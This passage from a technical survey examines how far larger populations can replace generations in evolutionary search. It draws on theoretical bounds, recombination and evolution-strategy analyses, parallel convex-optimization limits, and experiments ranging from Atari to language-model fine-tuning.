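If one birth in 100,000 has a beneficial mutation and each such mutation gives a 1% advantage, a population of a billion adapts only about 2.2 times as fast as one of a million. Experiments with *E. coli* also showed diminishing returns. Arjan de Visser and colleagues reported in 1999 that a higher mutation rate sped up adaptation only in populations that were small or already well adapted.

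The (1+λ) algorithm wastes improvements in the same way. If a million mutants of the million-bit string have four flips each, together they will correct nearly every wrong bit. The algorithm keeps only one mutant, and so at most four of these corrections. Recombination and averaging can keep more of them.

### When improvements are rare

Large populations can replace many more generations when useful mutations are rare. In LeadingOnes, a mutation must correct the first mismatch to raise the score, and it does so without spoiling the earlier matches with a probability of order 1/n. A one-at-a-time search therefore needs on the order of n² evaluations. Lehre and Sudholt proved that any mutation-only method needs at least on the order of

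n/ln(λ/n) + n²/λ

generations, with 1 in place of the logarithm when λ is below about 2.7n. The ordinary (1+λ) algorithm needs at most on the order of n + n²/λ.

The near-linear gain thus lasts until λ is about n. For a million-bit string, that is a million candidates per generation, compared with 55 for OneMax. If we again ignore constants, this λ cuts the number of generations from a trillion to about two million, a speed-up of half a million. But a high speed-up may only mean that the one-at-a-time search was very slow, and LeadingOnes still takes far more generations than OneMax does with the same λ.

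Beyond λ = n, several mutants per generation correct the first mismatch. Further gains depend on chance, because each later bit matches the target with a probability of about one half. If λ/n mutants correct the mismatch, the best of them gains about log₂(λ/n) further bits, so the returns to increasing λ are logarithmic here too.

*General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2012) covers a more extreme problem called Jump. The score rises as in OneMax until k bits remain wrong, and then only a mutation that corrects all k at once improves it. Testing one candidate at a time takes on the order of nᵏ evaluations. With n^(k−1) candidates per generation, the search takes at most on the order of n generations, and total evaluations rise by no more than a constant factor. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, testing a million candidates per generation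 replaces a billion successive attempts with roughly a thousand generations.

The best λ often changes during a run, because improvements become rarer. The adaptive method that Lässig and Sudholt proposed elsewhere doubles λ after every generation without an improvement and goes back to a single candidate after a success. If one mutation in a million is an improvement, this method finds one in about 20 generations and uses on average at most two million evaluations, compared with an average of one million for a one-at-a-time search.

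### Islands and migration

These results assume that a good candidate is available to every processor in the next generation. In an island model, each processor or group of processors has its own population, called an island, and islands send copies of good candidates to their neighbours. This migration requires less communication, but improvements spread more slowly.

Lässig and Sudholt gave general bounds for such models in a 2012 paper. Suppose a single island finds an improvement with probability s in each generation, so an improvement takes about 1/s generations on average. If the islands form a ring and each sends its best candidate to the next in every generation, after t generations about t islands have the current best candidate. Together they have made on the order of t² attempts to improve it. The expected wait is therefore on the order of 1/√s generations if there are enough islands.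 On a two-dimensional grid, the candidate reaches on the order of t² islands in t generations, and these have made about t³ attempts. The wait is then on the order of 1/∛s generations.

The table below shows the bounds for LeadingOnes with a million bits, again omitting constants. The second column gives the largest number of islands that keeps total evaluations within a constant factor of the total for one island.

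| Links between islands | Useful islands | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Grid | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Every island to every other | 1 million | 1 million |

For OneMax, the useful number of islands is only on the order of log n in all three cases, because even a single island finds most of its improvements quickly.

The figures for rings and grids are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer evaluations. But *Black-box complexity of parallel search with distributed populations* (Badkobeh, Lehre and Sudholt, 2015) proved that part of the loss is unavoidable. For a class of problems that includes LeadingOnes, rings and grids can require more evaluations than unrestricted communication, whatever mutation-only method the islands use.

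Slower communication can also help. Lissovoi and Witt (2017), in *A Runtime Analysis of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Optimization*, studied a problem called Maze, in which the best string changes over time. If all islands share their best candidate in every generation, the model is equivalent to the (1+λ) algorithm, which loses track of the best string even when λ is almost as large as n. With well-timed migration, on the order of log n islands can follow it. For such problems, keeping populations partly separate helps more than adding candidates.

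Experiments with islands also involve delays that the theory leaves out. *Island-Based Evolutionary Computation with Diverse Surrogates and Adaptive Knowledge Transfer*, a 2025 paper on high-dimensional optimisation, reports speed-ups that grew more slowly than the number of islands, which ranged from 4 to 25. Each island locked its model of the fitness measure while updating it, so other islands that needed the model had to wait.

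### How far the limits apply

The general bound does not depend on the details of OneMax and LeadingOnes, which are artificial problems. Lehre and Sudholt proved that it holds with overwhelming probability for any set of target strings, as long as the number of targets grows more slowly than a certain nearly exponential function of n. They applied it to versions of several practical problems, including colouring a network, dividing jobs between two machines and satisfying a list of logical conditions. In many cases the bound also applies to finding a local optimum, or a string close to one, so accepting a slightly worse answer does not avoid it.

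*When Switching Algorithms Helps* (Antipov and Doerr, 2026) examines nearly correct answers in more detail for the ordinary (1+λ) algorithm on OneMax. If the search may stop with n/λ bits still wrong, the paper's upper bound on evaluations no longer contains an n log n term, but it still allows on the order of n ln ln λ/ln λ generations. With a thousand candidates per generation and a million bits, the search would stop with 1,000 bits wrong. Stopping early saves work in the slow final stage, but increasing λ still reduces the number of generations by only a roughly logarithmic factor.

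The condition on the number of targets may fail for neural networks. Many different settings of a large network's connections compute nearly the same function, so there could be far more acceptable settings than the theorem allows. The right value of n is also unclear. In OneMax, n is the number of separate things the search must get right, but a network with a billion parameters may need far fewer than a billion separate improvements. The 72,000 generations in the worked example should therefore not be used as an estimate for training a network. The logarithmic returns could carry over to networks trained by mutation and selection, but these theorems do not prove that they do.

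For many other problems the bounds are too optimistic. They don't count computation between evaluations, and some of the algorithms that achieve low black-box complexity are unlike anything in practical use. Doerr describes an extreme version of Jump in which nearly all strings score either zero or n/2. A specially designed mutation-only method solves it in O(n^4.5) evaluations by using large samples to estimate how far a string is from the target. Ordinary evolutionary methods would typically need exponentially many. Thomas Jansen, Kenneth De Jong and Ingo Wegener constructed problems where producing more offspring per generation greatly increases the number of generations needed. Exact results for realistic problems are still scarce. *Running-time Analysis of (μ+λ) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation* (2025) describes the theory of population-based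 methods for combinatorial problems, such as route planning, as at an early stage.

The most important assumption is that every candidate has one parent. Antipov and Doerr proved that switching near the end of a OneMax search to an algorithm that recombines strings reduces total evaluations to the order of n log log n, which no mutation-only method can match. An algorithm designed specifically for OneMax does far better still. Scoring every one-bit change at once, as in the earlier 100-bit example, takes about a million evaluations for a million bits. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that scoring a smaller number of random strings is very probably enough to determine the target. According to Doerr, later work reduced the number needed to about 2n/log₂ n, or roughly 100,000 for a million bits. The algorithm can score all of these strings in one generation, calculate the target and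 submit it in the next.

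## What combining many members' results changes

Recombination lets one descendant inherit improvements that arose in different parents, so a population no longer has to discard most improvements. The physicist David MacKay calculated the size of this benefit in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003).

### MacKay's model of selection

In MacKay's model, each organism has a genome of G bits, and its fitness is the number of bits in their good state. Fitness is additive, as in OneMax, because each good bit adds one point whatever the other bits are. In each generation, N parents produce 2N children, and the fitter half survive. The fraction of good bits, f, is about one half in a random genome.

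Suppose first that children differ from their parents only by mutation, which flips each bit with probability m. Once f is above one half, these flips lower the average fitness by 2m(f − ½)G, while selecting the better half recovers about √(mG). At the best mutation rate this leaves a gain of

1 / (8(f − ½))

good bits per generation. This is 0.31 at f = 0.9 and 0.25 near perfection. MacKay counted a random genome as zero bits of information and a perfect one as G bits, so each good bit gained is worth two. The population therefore acquires roughly half a bit of information per generation, however long its genome.

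Now suppose that a child takes each bit at random from one of two parents. Where the parents agree, the child matches them. Where they differ, the child has an even chance of the good bit, so on average children are as fit as their parents. Recombination thus produces variation without the cost that mutation has. The spread of the children's fitness is proportional to √G, and selection raises fitness in each generation by about

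0.62 × √(f(1 − f)G).

For a genome of a million bits with f = 0.9, the gain is 187 good bits per generation, about 600 times that from mutation alone. A population that starts with random genomes reaches perfection in about 2.5√G generations, or 2,500, whereas with mutation alone it would need on the order of a million.

MacKay's formulas do not include the population size N, but they assume that N is large. One bit changes fitness by a single point, while members of a population with million-bit genomes differ by hundreds of points, so selection on any one bit is weak. In a small population, the good version of a bit can disappear by chance. Avoiding this takes a population on the order of √G log G for a genome of G bits, and a rough calculation for a million bits gives about 10,000 parents. Beyond that size, extra candidates help only by allowing stricter selection.

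The table compares this with the mutation-only results for a million-bit OneMax problem. The last two rows extend MacKay's approximations to 10,000 surviving parents.

| Method | Candidates per generation | Generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mutant at a time | 1 | 14 million | 14 million |
| Best of a million mutants | 1 million | 60,000 | 60 billion |
| Recombination, best half survive | 20,000 | 2,500 | 50 million |
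| Recombination, best 1% survive | 1 million | 800 | 800 million |

Recombination with 20,000 candidates per generation cuts the number of generations by a factor of more than 5,000 compared with one-at-a-time search, and needs fewer than four times as many evaluations. Using fifty times more candidates only cuts the remaining generations to about a third.

These figures depend on additive fitness. MacKay also assumed that recombination mixes the genes thoroughly enough to make them statistically independent. If genes interact, recombination can break up combinations that work. Suppose two bits score only when they are equal. A parent with 00 and a parent with 11 both score, but half of their children have 01 or 10 and do not score.

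Other writers have argued for a much lower limit that recombination cannot raise. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* put the maximum for a mammalian gene pool at one bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restated a 1995 result that the usual rate is a small fraction of a bit.

At least part of the disagreement is about how to count. Selecting the better half at most doubles the frequency of any genotype, so by the standard measure, relative entropy, the gene pool after selection differs from the pool before it by at most one bit. Over many generations the difference can grow faster than the sum of the steps, because for small shifts relative entropy grows with the square of the shift. In MacKay's model with a million genes, the first generation raises the frequency of the good version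 of each gene from 50% to about 50.03%, a difference of 0.28 bits over the whole genome. Ten similar generations put the population about 28 bits from its starting point, not 2.8, and after 2,500 generations the difference is a million bits. Hundreds of genes can therefore improve per generation even though each generation changes the pool by at most one bit.

### Evolvability and parallel learning

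The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a more general model, which does not assume that fitness is additive. It models evolution as changes to a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each situation an organism might meet. An ideal rule gives the best answer every time. A rule's performance is the probability that it agrees with the ideal rule minus the probability that it disagrees, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

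Lev Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes how a generation works. A mutation procedure generates a pool of variants of the current rule. A variant counts as beneficial if its performance, estimated from a sample of situations, beats the current rule's by more than a set tolerance. One beneficial variant, chosen at random, becomes the next rule. If there are none, the next rule is a variant that performs about as well as the current one. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if, from any starting rule, this process very probably comes within ε of perfect performance, and the number of generations, the size of the pool, the size of the sample and the inverse of the tolerance are all at most polynomial in 1/ε and n, the size of the description of a situation.

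Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of rules is evolvable exactly when an algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the algorithm proposes a rule and receives its approximate correlation with the ideal rule. As Feldman explains in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), an algorithm that sees random examples of the ideal rule can simulate any such evolutionary process, but evolution can't simulate every algorithm that learns from examples. For instance, the ideal rule might be whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. With random inputs, a guess at the wrong subset has zero correlation with the ideal rule, however close the guess is. Scores therefore don't show which wrong guesses are closer, and a search has to try exponentially many subsets. An algorithm that sees slightly more than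 n examples can find the subset by solving linear equations.

Valiant's original process has one parent per generation. In "Evolution with Recombination" (2011), Varun Kanade added a procedure that takes two rules and produces descendants of both. He compared the resulting process with a parallel learner that has a polynomial number of processors. In each step, every processor can make one correlational query, do a polynomial amount of computation and send a message to all the others. According to Reyzin's survey, Kanade proved that any class C learnable in this way in T query steps is evolvable under recombination in O(T log²(n/ε)) generations.

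One class of rules outputs yes when every bit in a certain set is 1. If inputs are random, a parallel learner can query the correlation of all n bits with the ideal rule in one step and keep the bits with a noticeable correlation. When the set is so large that no bit has one, the ideal rule almost never outputs yes, so a rule that always outputs no is accurate enough. T is therefore a constant, and the number of generations grows only as log²(n/ε).

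The theorem does not cover the converse, but the argument for it is simpler. A parallel learner can estimate the performance of an entire generation in one step, so evolution with recombination should need at least as many generations as the best parallel learner needs steps. Tasks that require a long chain of dependent queries therefore remain slow to evolve. Kanade's proof uses representations and recombination rules designed to pass messages through the population, and ordinary crossover may do much worse. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), which ran a genetic algorithm on several classes of rules, describes the theory as largely unexplored outside formal proofs.

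### Averaging scores in an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies combine results more directly, through their score-weighted average of random noise. Let θ be the current list of d parameters, F(θ) its score, ε₁, …, ε_λ the lists of noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ the size of the perturbations. Each generation moves θ a short way in the direction

g = (1/(λσ)) × Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

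On average, g equals the gradient of a smoothed score, the mean of F over points normally distributed around θ.

A single term of this sum is a very poor estimate. If σ is small, F(θ + σε) is roughly F(θ) + σ(∇F·ε), where ∇F is the gradient. Programs usually subtract a baseline such as F(θ) from each score, which leaves the average of g unchanged and removes much of the noise. Each term is then about (∇F·ε)ε. This has the right average, but it also contains a random error about as large as the gradient itself in each of the d directions. The mean squared error of one term is (d + 1)|∇F|², and averaging λ independent terms reduces it to

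((d + 1)/λ) × |∇F|².

With a million parameters and a population of 10,000, the error is still about ten times as long as the gradient. But the method can make progress by taking small steps, because the errors of successive generations largely cancel while the uphill parts accumulate.

A larger population allows longer steps. If the score curves equally in all directions and the step length is the best possible, the expected gain per generation is a fraction

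λ / (λ + d + 1)

of the gain from a step along the exact gradient. For λ far below d this is nearly proportional to λ. At λ = d it is about one half, and no further increase can do more than double it. The next table assumes a million parameters and a problem that takes 1,000 steps with exact gradients.

| Population size (λ) | Generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
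| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 2 billion |
| 10 million | 1,100 | 11 billion |
| 1 billion | 1,001 | 1 trillion |

Up to about 100,000 candidates, a larger population reduces the number of generations needed, with almost no increase in total evaluations. By the same calculation, moving along only the best of 1,000 perturbations gains about 1/100 as much as moving along their weighted average. With a million perturbations, it gains about 1/20,000 as much.

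The number that matters is often not d itself. If H is the matrix of curvatures, the same calculation replaces d with the effective dimension

tr(H) × |∇F|² / (∇FᵀH∇F),

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures over all directions (counted as positive). Suppose that 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 999,900 have a curvature of one millionth. While the gradient lies along the steep directions, the effective dimension is about 101, so a population of a few hundred gets most of the possible gain. Once the steep directions are nearly optimal and the gradient lies along the flat ones, it rises to about 100 million. The useful population can therefore grow greatly during a run. Noise in the scores raises it too, because some of the averaging goes into cancelling that noise. Ordinary gradient training has a similar threshold in the amount of data per step, the critical batch size.

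### When only the ranking counts

Many evolution strategies use only the order of the candidates' scores, which makes them less sensitive to extreme values. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* describes an earlier finding that some widely used strategies can at best shrink the distance to the optimum by a constant factor per generation, and that this factor approaches 1 as the dimension grows. *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* (Teytaud and Fournier, 2008) works out how much a larger population can help.

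They argue by counting outcomes. If a generation can end in at most K different ways, then n generations can lead to at most Kⁿ different answers. The search needs a possible answer close enough to every place where the optimum might be. In d dimensions, each extra bit of precision per coordinate multiplies the number of answers needed by 2ᵈ. The search can therefore gain at most about (log₂ K)/d bits per coordinate in each generation.

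For a method that uses only the set of selected candidates, K is the number of different sets that selection could pick out. At first sight this is up to 2^λ. But the candidates above a certain score all lie inside one contour of the fitness function, and simple contours cannot separate the points in every possible way. The VC-dimension, V, is the size of the largest set of points from which the contours can pick out every subset. Teytaud and Fournier showed that K is at most λ^V, so the gain is at most

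V log₂ λ / d

bits per coordinate per generation. They applied this to the sphere function, where fitness depends only on the distance from a hidden point and V is d + 1. For general quadratic functions with elliptical contours V is at most d + d(d + 1)/2, so the bound there is looser by a factor of order d.

When λ is below d, the cruder limit of 2^λ is tighter and allows λ/d bits, which grows linearly with λ. When λ is well above d, a sharper form of the same counting lemma allows about log₂(eλ/d) bits. For the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the maximum is 0.1 bits with 100 candidates, 2 bits with 2,000 and about 12 bits with two million. Teytaud and Fournier also considered methods that use the full order of the candidates. On the sphere, the achievable rate rises from order 1/d with one candidate to a constant with 2d candidates, and for large λ the speed-up is at most logarithmic.

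Using the scores themselves can remove this limit. If each score is the exact distance to the hidden point, d + 1 well-placed candidates are enough to calculate the point's position, and the search can end in the next generation. But that calculation requires knowing that the function is a sphere.

### An unlimited population

As λ grows without limit, the noise in an evolution strategy's estimate g vanishes, leaving the exact gradient of the smoothed score. The method is then gradient ascent on that smoothed score, and it needs as many steps as gradient ascent does. Smoothing can remove small bumps where an ordinary gradient method might get stuck, but if σ is too large, it also blurs the features that distinguish a good solution from a mediocre one.

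The number of steps depends mainly on the shape of the landscape. For a quadratic function, the usual measure of this shape is the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Gradient descent needs about (κ/2) × ln 1,000 steps to reduce the distance to the optimum a thousandfold, or about 35,000 steps when κ = 10,000. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, replaces κ with its square root and reduces the number to about 350. In this example, adding momentum saves far more steps than any increase in an already large population would.

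A large population could also measure more than a gradient. An exactly quadratic function of d parameters has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. That many well-chosen evaluations determine all of them in one generation, and the algorithm can then calculate the optimum. For a million parameters, this takes about 500 billion evaluations. So the step count of gradient descent does not limit every method, and a general limit has to cover every algorithm, however it uses the scores.

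### Lower bounds on rounds

Arkadi Nemirovski began the study of such limits in 1994. He asked how many rounds an algorithm needs to minimize a convex function, which has no local minima other than the global one, if it can query many points per round. In *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019), Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues proved the strongest of the bounds described here. Their functions are defined on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and have limited slope but can have sharp creases. Each query returns the function's value and gradient at a point.

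With one query per round, gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum in about 1/ε² rounds. Bubeck and colleagues showed that when this number is below about √d, where d is the number of parameters, no algorithm does substantially better in the worst case, even if it makes random choices and any polynomial number of queries per round. For a trillion parameters, √d is a million.

The proof builds on Nemirovski's construction. It hides N random directions v₁, …, v_N at right angles to one another, and defines the function

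max over i of (vᵢ·x − iγ),

where γ is a small positive number. In a space of high dimension, any point chosen without knowledge of vᵢ is almost certainly nearly at right angles to it. If the algorithm knows the first few directions, every point it can query gives nearly zero for all the unknown ones. The terms −iγ then decide which of these is largest, and that is always the first. Thousands of queries in the same round therefore reveal the same new direction, and only the next round can reveal another. The minimum lies at −1/√N or below, and reaching it requires all N directions.

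The offsets γ add up, which limits this version of the argument to about d^(1/3) rounds. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018), Balkanski and Singer proved the bound up to that number of rounds before learning of Nemirovski's similar result for a box-shaped measure of distance. Bubeck and colleagues extended it to √d rounds by adding a second function that hides the directions from any query far from the centre. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), by Jelena Diakonikolas and Cristóbal Guzmán, covers other ways of measuring distance.

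These results apply to population-based methods even though such methods use only scores. Balkanski and Singer point out that a polynomial number of scores around a point can supply the gradient at that point within the same round. The bound covers mutation, recombination, averaging and any other way of using the members' results.

Parallel queries do help when the required accuracy is high relative to the dimension. In 2012, John Duchi, Peter Bartlett and Martin Wainwright described a method that smooths the function by sampling many nearby points in parallel, much as an evolution strategy does, and then uses a form of momentum. It needs about d^(1/4)/ε rounds. Bubeck and colleagues reduced this to about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) by extracting more than the gradient from each batch of samples. For a million dimensions and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent takes a million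 rounds, the 2012 method about 32,000 and the newer one 10,000. The newer method thus takes 99% fewer rounds than gradient descent, but its guarantee allows for about 10¹⁶ queries in total, ten billion times as many as gradient descent uses.

The bounds do not apply when the number of dimensions, d, is small enough that an algorithm can feasibly make exponentially many queries in d. Using a single round is impractical when d is large, because even a constant error then requires exponentially many samples, according to an earlier proof that Balkanski and Singer cite. Doerr notes that most discrete problems also need far more evaluations if none of them can depend on earlier results.

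The convex bounds are also worst-case results for functions with creases, and each round may yield more information about a smooth function, as the quadratic example shows. The loss functions of neural networks are usually not convex. Any class of problems that includes the hard convex functions is at least as hard in the worst case, but a particular network may be much easier to train. Some structured problems are also much easier to parallelize. One is choosing a limited number of items from n candidates when their joint value has diminishing returns, such as sites for sensors with overlapping ranges. This once seemed to need a number of rounds proportional to n. In 2018, Balkanski and Singer, and several other groups, found methods that need only on the order of log n rounds to get close to the best value achievable in polynomial time.

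## What experiments with very large populations show

Experiments can measure the trade-off between population size and number of generations on particular tasks, but many only measure how fast a given population runs on more hardware. To find out whether extra candidates replace generations, an experimenter has to vary the population size and compare either the number of generations needed to reach the same score or the scores reached with the same number of evaluations.

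### Video games and simulated robots

In 2017 Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. Reaching a score of 6,000 took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. The speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of cores, as one would expect if the same population ran on more cores, so it is evidence of higher throughput, not fewer generations. Later papers give different population sizes. Sarkar and colleagues put the maximum at 1,440, while *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000. With 10,000 candidates, each generation would need seven waves of evaluations on 1,440 cores, so more cores could have shortened the run further.

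The same method learned 51 Atari video games from a billion frames each, in about an hour per game on 720 cores. It scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28 than A3C, a gradient-based method that trained for a day. Runs on Pong converged after only around 100 updates, or generations.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple genetic algorithm on 13 Atari games. Each generation had 1,000 networks, each with more than four million parameters. The best networks became parents, and their offspring were copies with random noise added, without recombination or averaging. A run used a billion frames, which allowed between 348 and 1,834 generations, or very roughly half a million to two million episodes of play. Each run took about an hour on 720 cores, or four hours on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. The genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy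 and the gradient-based method DQN each had the best score on three games, and A3C, another gradient-based method, had the best score on four.

Such and colleagues also spent about the same number of frames testing random networks and kept the best one. This is equivalent to running a single very large generation, so the experiment compares one large generation with many smaller ones. The genetic algorithm scored higher on all 13 games, significantly so in the statistical sense on nine. Running it for six billion frames with the same population size, and therefore for more generations, further raised the score on every game. The table gives five examples.

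| Game | Random networks, 1 billion frames | Genetic algorithm, 1 billion | Genetic algorithm, 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Zaxxon | 2,538 | 6,180 | 7,864 |
| Gravitar | 431 | 476 | 764 |
| Assault | 649 | 714 | 814 |

The benefit of depth varied greatly between games. On Skiing and Venture, the first generation beat DQN's final score before any selection. On humanoid walking, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and still did slightly worse. That fits the earlier calculation that averaging many perturbations gains far more from each generation than copying the best few.

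### 39 generations instead of 19,532

*Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (Lim, Grillotti and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case of a larger population replacing generations. Quality-diversity methods look for a large collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The study uses one called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviors into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. For a walking robot, the cells can be defined by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. In each generation, the algorithm picks random candidates from the collection, alters them, and puts each result in its cell if it is better than the candidate already there.

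Lim and colleagues tested four simulated robot tasks with five million evaluations per run, varying only the number per generation. Runs with 256 candidates per generation had 19,532 generations, and runs with 131,072 had 39, about 500 times fewer. The final scores, which add up the fitness of all the cells, did not differ significantly over ten repetitions. The same was true of two standard mathematical test functions with 20 million evaluations. Larger populations tended to improve more slowly per evaluation before reaching the same final score.

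On one task, a single A100 graphics processor reached 30,846 evaluations a second with 65,536 candidates per generation. It completed a million evaluations in 69 seconds, while two common Python programs took 108 and 121 minutes on 32 processor cores. Beyond about 65,536 candidates, the A100 was fully occupied, so larger generations no longer saved time.

The structure of MAP-Elites probably explains much of this result. The robot tasks had between 1,600 and 10,000 cells, and a candidate competes only with others in its own cell. The algorithm can therefore keep thousands of improvements from one generation, whereas an algorithm that keeps a single winner would keep only one. Even 131,072 candidates provide only 13 to 82 offspring per cell once the collection is full. The score also rewards filling many cells, which is easy to do in parallel. A search for one very good solution might need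 more generations, and Lim and colleagues warn that even MAP-Elites needs enough of them for new solutions to serve as stepping stones.

### A million copies of a language model

Large populations are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. If every candidate has its own version of every weight, the processor uses each weight only once after fetching it, which gives less than one operation per byte.

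The method of Sarkar and colleagues, called EGGROLL, avoids this by using simpler perturbations. For each matrix of weights M, a candidate draws two random lists of numbers, a and b, and adds σabᵀ to the matrix. For an input u, the perturbed layer then computes

Mu + σ(b·u)a.

All candidates share the matrix M, so the processor can handle them together, and each candidate adds only a little arithmetic. With large populations, this made training more than a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. Training reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

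Although each perturbation is very restricted, the average of many is not. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates how much the restriction adds to the sampling error. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, ordinary perturbations give an error factor of mn + 1, and EGGROLL's simplest perturbations add 2(m + n + 1). With 1,000 rows and columns, the increase is 0.4%, so EGGROLL needs almost no extra candidates. The released program evaluates each direction twice, once adding the perturbation and once subtracting it. The same paper shows that using the other candidates' scores as a baseline gives the same update on average with only one evaluation per direction.

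Sarkar and colleagues then trained a small language model from scratch on one graphics processor, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The model has about 4.9 million parameters, all whole numbers from −127 to 127. Every run used 16 sequences of text per generation. With a large population, the error on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte. Gradient descent, using batches of the same size, reached 3.58 on a different type of model with the same number and width of layers. The million-member run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent.

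In this experiment, larger populations reached a lower error after the same number of generations, so the extra candidates did more than raise throughput. But the improvement took much more computation. According to the acknowledgements, Andreas Kirsch noticed that the error had a log-linear relation to the number of operations, which suggests that each tenfold increase in computation brings a similar reduction in error. The size of each update followed the same schedule for all populations, so larger populations made the updates more accurate but not larger. Larger updates might have saved more generations.

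The amount of text also limited the gain. In further runs, Sarkar and colleagues varied both the population and the number of sequences, and found that a population of λ needs about λ/4,096 sequences per generation to do nearly as well as it can. With only four sequences, 262,144 candidates did about as well as 1,048,576. By this rule, the 16 sequences in the main experiment were enough for only about 65,000 candidates, and the million-member run would have needed 256.

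### Fine-tuning with 30 candidates

Evolution strategies have worked with tiny populations in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. They used 30 candidates per generation for 500 generations, or 15,000 candidates in total. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters went from solving 10.0% of the puzzles to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5% with the same number of puzzle attempts. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as ending a long-held assumption that evolution strategies need populations in the thousands.

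Even a population of 30 allowed a lot of parallel computation. The training set had 200 puzzles, so if each candidate attempted all of them, every generation produced 6,000 answers that the computers could write at the same time. Sarkar and colleagues produced a similar number, 8,192 per update, when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with eight graphics processors. They used a much larger population of perturbations but gave each one fewer questions.

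Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, on the same hardware and for the same time. On Countdown, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and one graphics processor, EGGROLL made 618 updates, each based on 1,024 answers, while GRPO made 915, each based on 64. The model trained with EGGROLL solved 35% of the puzzles, compared with 23% for the one trained with GRPO. EGGROLL's advantage came partly from higher throughput, since it produced about 11 times as many answers. In another experiment, 12 hours of training on 32 graphics processors raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 7% to 33%.

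These comparisons are between methods and do not vary the population within one method. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) did vary it, testing populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates on school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters needed at least 32 candidates, since with 8 or 16 its score declined later in training. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the scores with 16, 32 and 64 candidates stayed much closer together. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) found that the improvement per update levels off at a population of about 30.

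Even 30 may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) tried to explain why earlier work had succeeded with one candidate when the score was graded, but often needed about 30 when each answer counted only as right or wrong. They trace most of the difference to the way many programs rescale the scores in each generation to a fixed spread. With two candidates, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1 unless the two are tied, so a lucky difference of one question moves the model as far as a large and reliable difference. Without rescaling, populations of two improved capable models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the rescaled versions got worse or collapsed.

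Right-or-wrong scoring has another weakness in small populations. With two candidates, a generation provides no information if both answer the same number of questions correctly. Cho and Han derived a formula for how often this happens from the model's accuracy, the number of questions and the correlation between the two candidates' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.02 on average in 12 tests. They do not conclude that two candidates are always enough, and a run with two could need many more generations than a run with 30.

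### Testing the low-dimension explanation

Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 candidates may be enough because fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a model can learn the task by changing its parameters in only a few directions. Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta reported evidence of this low dimension in 2020. They fine-tuned a language model by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random mapping spread over all of its parameters, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task.

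Salimans and colleagues had already explained why the number of parameters can be a poor measure of how hard a problem is for an evolution strategy. Duplicating every input to a model that predicts one quantity doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and the evolution strategy behaves the same way once the noise and step size are rescaled. They also got slightly better results with larger networks on Atari.

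The experiments with different model sizes support this view. The smallest model needed the most candidates. If the useful population were proportional to the number of parameters, the model with 3 billion parameters would have needed six times as many candidates as the one with 0.5 billion. However, the models also differed in how well they could already solve the problems, and a weak model's scores are noisier because it rarely answers correctly.

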